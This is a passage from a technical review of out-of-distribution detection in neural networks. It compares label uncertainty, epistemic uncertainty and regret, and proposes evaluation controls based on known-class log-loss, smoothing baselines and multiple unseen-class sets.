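Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier's uncertainty concerns which known label to assign, whereas out-of-distribution detection concerns whether the input came from the training distribution at all. A network that separates cats from dogs may be confident about an aeroplane if the aeroplane happens to have the features that distinguish the two animals.

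Many ImageNet photographs should get high uncertainty because they show objects from more than one class. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with images from unseen classes, uncertainty scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6. They then looked for unseen images with low uncertainty. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, thresholds that accepted 95% of known images also accepted more than 60% of out-of-distribution images on average. On photographs of striped textures, all the methods did about as well as chance.

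A language test gave even worse results. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was right 96.3% of the time on familiar material. At the 95% threshold, it accepted more than 95% of examples from SNLI and more than 92% from QNLI, both outside collections. QNLI is the better evidence because it pairs questions with sentences, whereas SNLI has the same three labels as the training data, so the model's confidence there may be justified.

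Changing the score may not help if the network has discarded the relevant information. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, and its internal representations of them overlapped, so the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class had an AUROC of only 0.537.

To estimate how much information larger networks keep, researchers trained a linear classifier to separate the representations of known and unseen images. Even with a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on a difficult collection of images. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is a little strong, since a nonlinear classifier might recover more information.

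Li and colleagues also reject epistemic uncertainty as a remedy. A Bayesian classifier averages the predictions of many possible networks, weighted by how well each explains the training data. With more data, the weight concentrates on networks that make similar predictions, so epistemic uncertainty shrinks towards zero even though zebras remain just as unfamiliar. To illustrate this, they fitted a Bayesian last layer to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks from the features of a trained network. As they added training data, OOD detection got worse and approached that of a single set of weights.

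Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, had made a similar point with a thought experiment. Suppose there are only two candidate rules, and they give different answers for every input. The training data soon show which rule is right, which removes all epistemic uncertainty, even about inputs unlike anything in training. They also studied infinitely wide networks, for which exact Bayesian calculation is possible. With a standard ReLU design, uncertainty didn't follow the data closely enough to detect unfamiliar inputs well, so the approximations that real networks require are not the only cause of poor detection. Their tests used small, low-dimensional problems.

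The argument about growing data doesn't hold for every model, however. Suppose two networks make the same predictions for every cat, dog and horse, but one classifies a zebra as a horse and the other classifies it as a dog. Adding more cats, dogs and horses to the training set can't rule out either network, because both fit that data equally well, so the uncertainty about zebras remains. Epistemic uncertainty disappears only if the known inputs determine what the model predicts for every input. They can do this for a single linear layer on fixed features, which Li and colleagues tested, but a whole network is much less constrained. Their experiment does show that epistemic uncertainty can fall without unfamiliar inputs becoming rarer or easier to recognise.

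### Regret on known inputs

Paplhám and colleagues argue that common epistemic scores measure *regret* rather than unfamiliarity. Regret is the expected loss of the classifier's prediction minus that of the best possible prediction for the same input. For the blurry photograph in the first example of log-loss, the overconfident report's regret is 0.972 − 0.802 = 0.170. No classifier can avoid the other 0.802, which comes from the photograph's ambiguity.

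Hofman and colleagues show that mutual information is the log-loss regret averaged over a Bayesian classifier's posterior distribution. A high score then means that a better model could predict the input much more accurately, which doesn't necessarily mean that the input came from a different source than the training data.

Measuring actual regret requires true probabilities, which a dataset with one label per image can't supply. The researchers therefore used datasets in which several people had labelled each image. CIFAR-10H, for example, has about fifty labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The researchers ranked 14 methods by how well each one's epistemic score identified high-regret images, and again by how well it detected OOD images. The table gives the rank correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The last column compares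 two regret rankings from separately trained networks.

| Dataset | Regret and near OOD | Regret and far OOD | Regret, two training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (objects) | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| APPA-REAL (ages of faces) | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.92 |

On a suite of image datasets from fields such as microscopy, the median correlation between regret and OOD detection was 0.21. The regret rankings are stable on the two datasets in the table, so random differences in training can't explain the low correlations there. With only 14 methods, though, 0.18 is a rough estimate, and the true correlation could be moderate. The correlation also depends on the loss, and on CIFAR-10H it ranged from 0.22 to 0.53 under the Brier and zero-one losses.

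Paplhám and colleagues conclude that researchers should name the decision that an epistemic score is meant to support. Researchers should measure regret if they want to know which images of known classes a better model would classify more accurately. But regret under log-loss is undefined for an image from an unseen class, such as a zebra, because even the best available prediction has an infinite loss. Their evaluation can correct general claims about epistemic uncertainty, but it can't replace a test on unseen classes.

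### Why researchers still test on unfamiliar inputs

The strongest evidence for OOD tests is that simple scores do much better on them than you might expect from the criticisms. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) report in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that entropy or maximum probability from an ordinary network reaches an AUROC of 75% to 99%, depending on the datasets and the design, compared with 50% for chance. Methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 points.

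Pearce and colleagues give two reasons why networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar images. Training tends to spread the classes evenly in the network's final layer, which leaves a large region of low confidence between them. Deep networks also filter for the features that distinguish the known classes. An unfamiliar image usually contains fewer of these features, or contains them in odd combinations, so it produces weaker activations. This shrinks the logits, as a higher temperature would, and makes the prediction more even. They consider only images with normal pixel values, so their explanation doesn't contradict the proof by Hein and colleagues.

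To test the first reason, the researchers trained small networks on three MNIST digits, with the final layer's weights either fixed in various arrangements or trained freely. All the networks were about 99.5% accurate on digits, but only those with evenly spread or freely trained weights were good at separating digits from clothing. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test therefore revealed a difference between the networks that didn't show up in their accuracy.

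Pearce and colleagues' account explains why label uncertainty often rises on unfamiliar images, but it doesn't guarantee a rise. They say they focus on standard datasets with little ambiguity. They also found that confidence fails to distinguish unfamiliar images from known ones mainly when the two overlap in the final layer. Li and colleagues later saw the same failure with cats and dogs. Both papers report that pre-training on large datasets helps.

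A classifier can do well on an out-of-distribution (OOD) test even when its predictions on unfamiliar inputs are far from uniform. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) reports an MNIST classifier whose maximum probability averaged 92% on images of letters, yet its AUROC for separating letters from digits was 85%. The paper warns against treating softmax probabilities directly as confidence, but describes the difference in these probabilities between known and unfamiliar inputs as large enough for detection.

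Others keep the tests but make them more realistic. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained models to predict deaths among intensive-care patients from their first 48 hours of records. Ordinary networks had an AUROC of about 0.85 for predicting death. The researchers then left whole groups out of training, such as newborns, elective admissions and patients with particular diagnoses, and checked whether the models were more uncertain about them. Newborns were the only group the models could detect. When the researchers multiplied one measurement by up to 10,000, most of the neural models became worse at detecting the change as the value grew more extreme, and did worse than chance. These patients still belonged to the known classes, since each either survived or died, but the tests showed that a model can predict deaths well and still fail to recognise unfamiliar patients.

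*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) addresses the problem of ambiguity by training on both clear and ambiguous digits and using clothing as the unfamiliar set. A good method should give high aleatoric uncertainty on the ambiguous digits and high epistemic uncertainty on the clothing. A method that only raises entropy everywhere can't do both.

### Controls for an informative score

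The first control is to report the log-loss on known classes alongside L. The classifier from the smoothing example, which was equally confident about everything, shows what this control can and can't detect. The last row adds a classifier that makes the same predictions as the smoothed classifier on known inputs but predicts a uniform distribution on 80% of unseen inputs.

| Classifier | Known-class log-loss | L, unseen classes | AUROC |
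|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 12.43 | 50% |
| Smoothed | 0.31 | 4.68 | 50% |
| Always uniform | 2.30 | 2.30 | 50% |
| Recognises 80% of unseen inputs | 0.31 | 2.78 | 90% |

Log-loss on the known classes rules out a classifier that always makes uniform predictions. It should also include shifted inputs from those classes, such as the horse in fog. Li and colleagues found that training a CIFAR-10 network towards uniform predictions on outliers improved detection on most collections of new classes, but lowered its accuracy on shifted images by more than 10%. A test on clean images alone would miss much of that drop.

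Smoothing improved both log-losses in the table, so known-class log-loss doesn't expose it. An evaluator therefore needs a smoothed version of the plain classifier as a baseline. A new method with an L of 5.00 would score much better than the original classifier's 12.43, but worse than the smoothed classifier, which achieves its score without recognising unfamiliar inputs. The evaluator should choose the amount of smoothing, or the temperature, using log-loss on known validation images, because choosing it to minimise L would lead back to the uniform prediction. Every competing method should get the same adjustment, so that any remaining difference in L can't come from recalibration alone.

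The *probly* results showed that evaluators need several sets of unseen classes. The 2016 baseline's AUROC on MNIST ranged from 85% for letters to 99% for one kind of random noise, so testing on that noise alone would have made detection look almost solved. Evaluators should include classes that resemble the known ones and report the score for each set separately. Adding ambiguous known inputs, as Dirty-MNIST does, makes it harder for a method to score well by being uncertain about anything difficult.

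Evaluators should report the clipping value and both the mean and median of L, for the smoothed baseline as well as the new method. Clipping is a kind of smoothing. In the ten-class example, raising the small probabilities to a minimum of 0.001 lowers L from 12.43 to 6.22, the same improvement as mixing in 1% of the uniform distribution.
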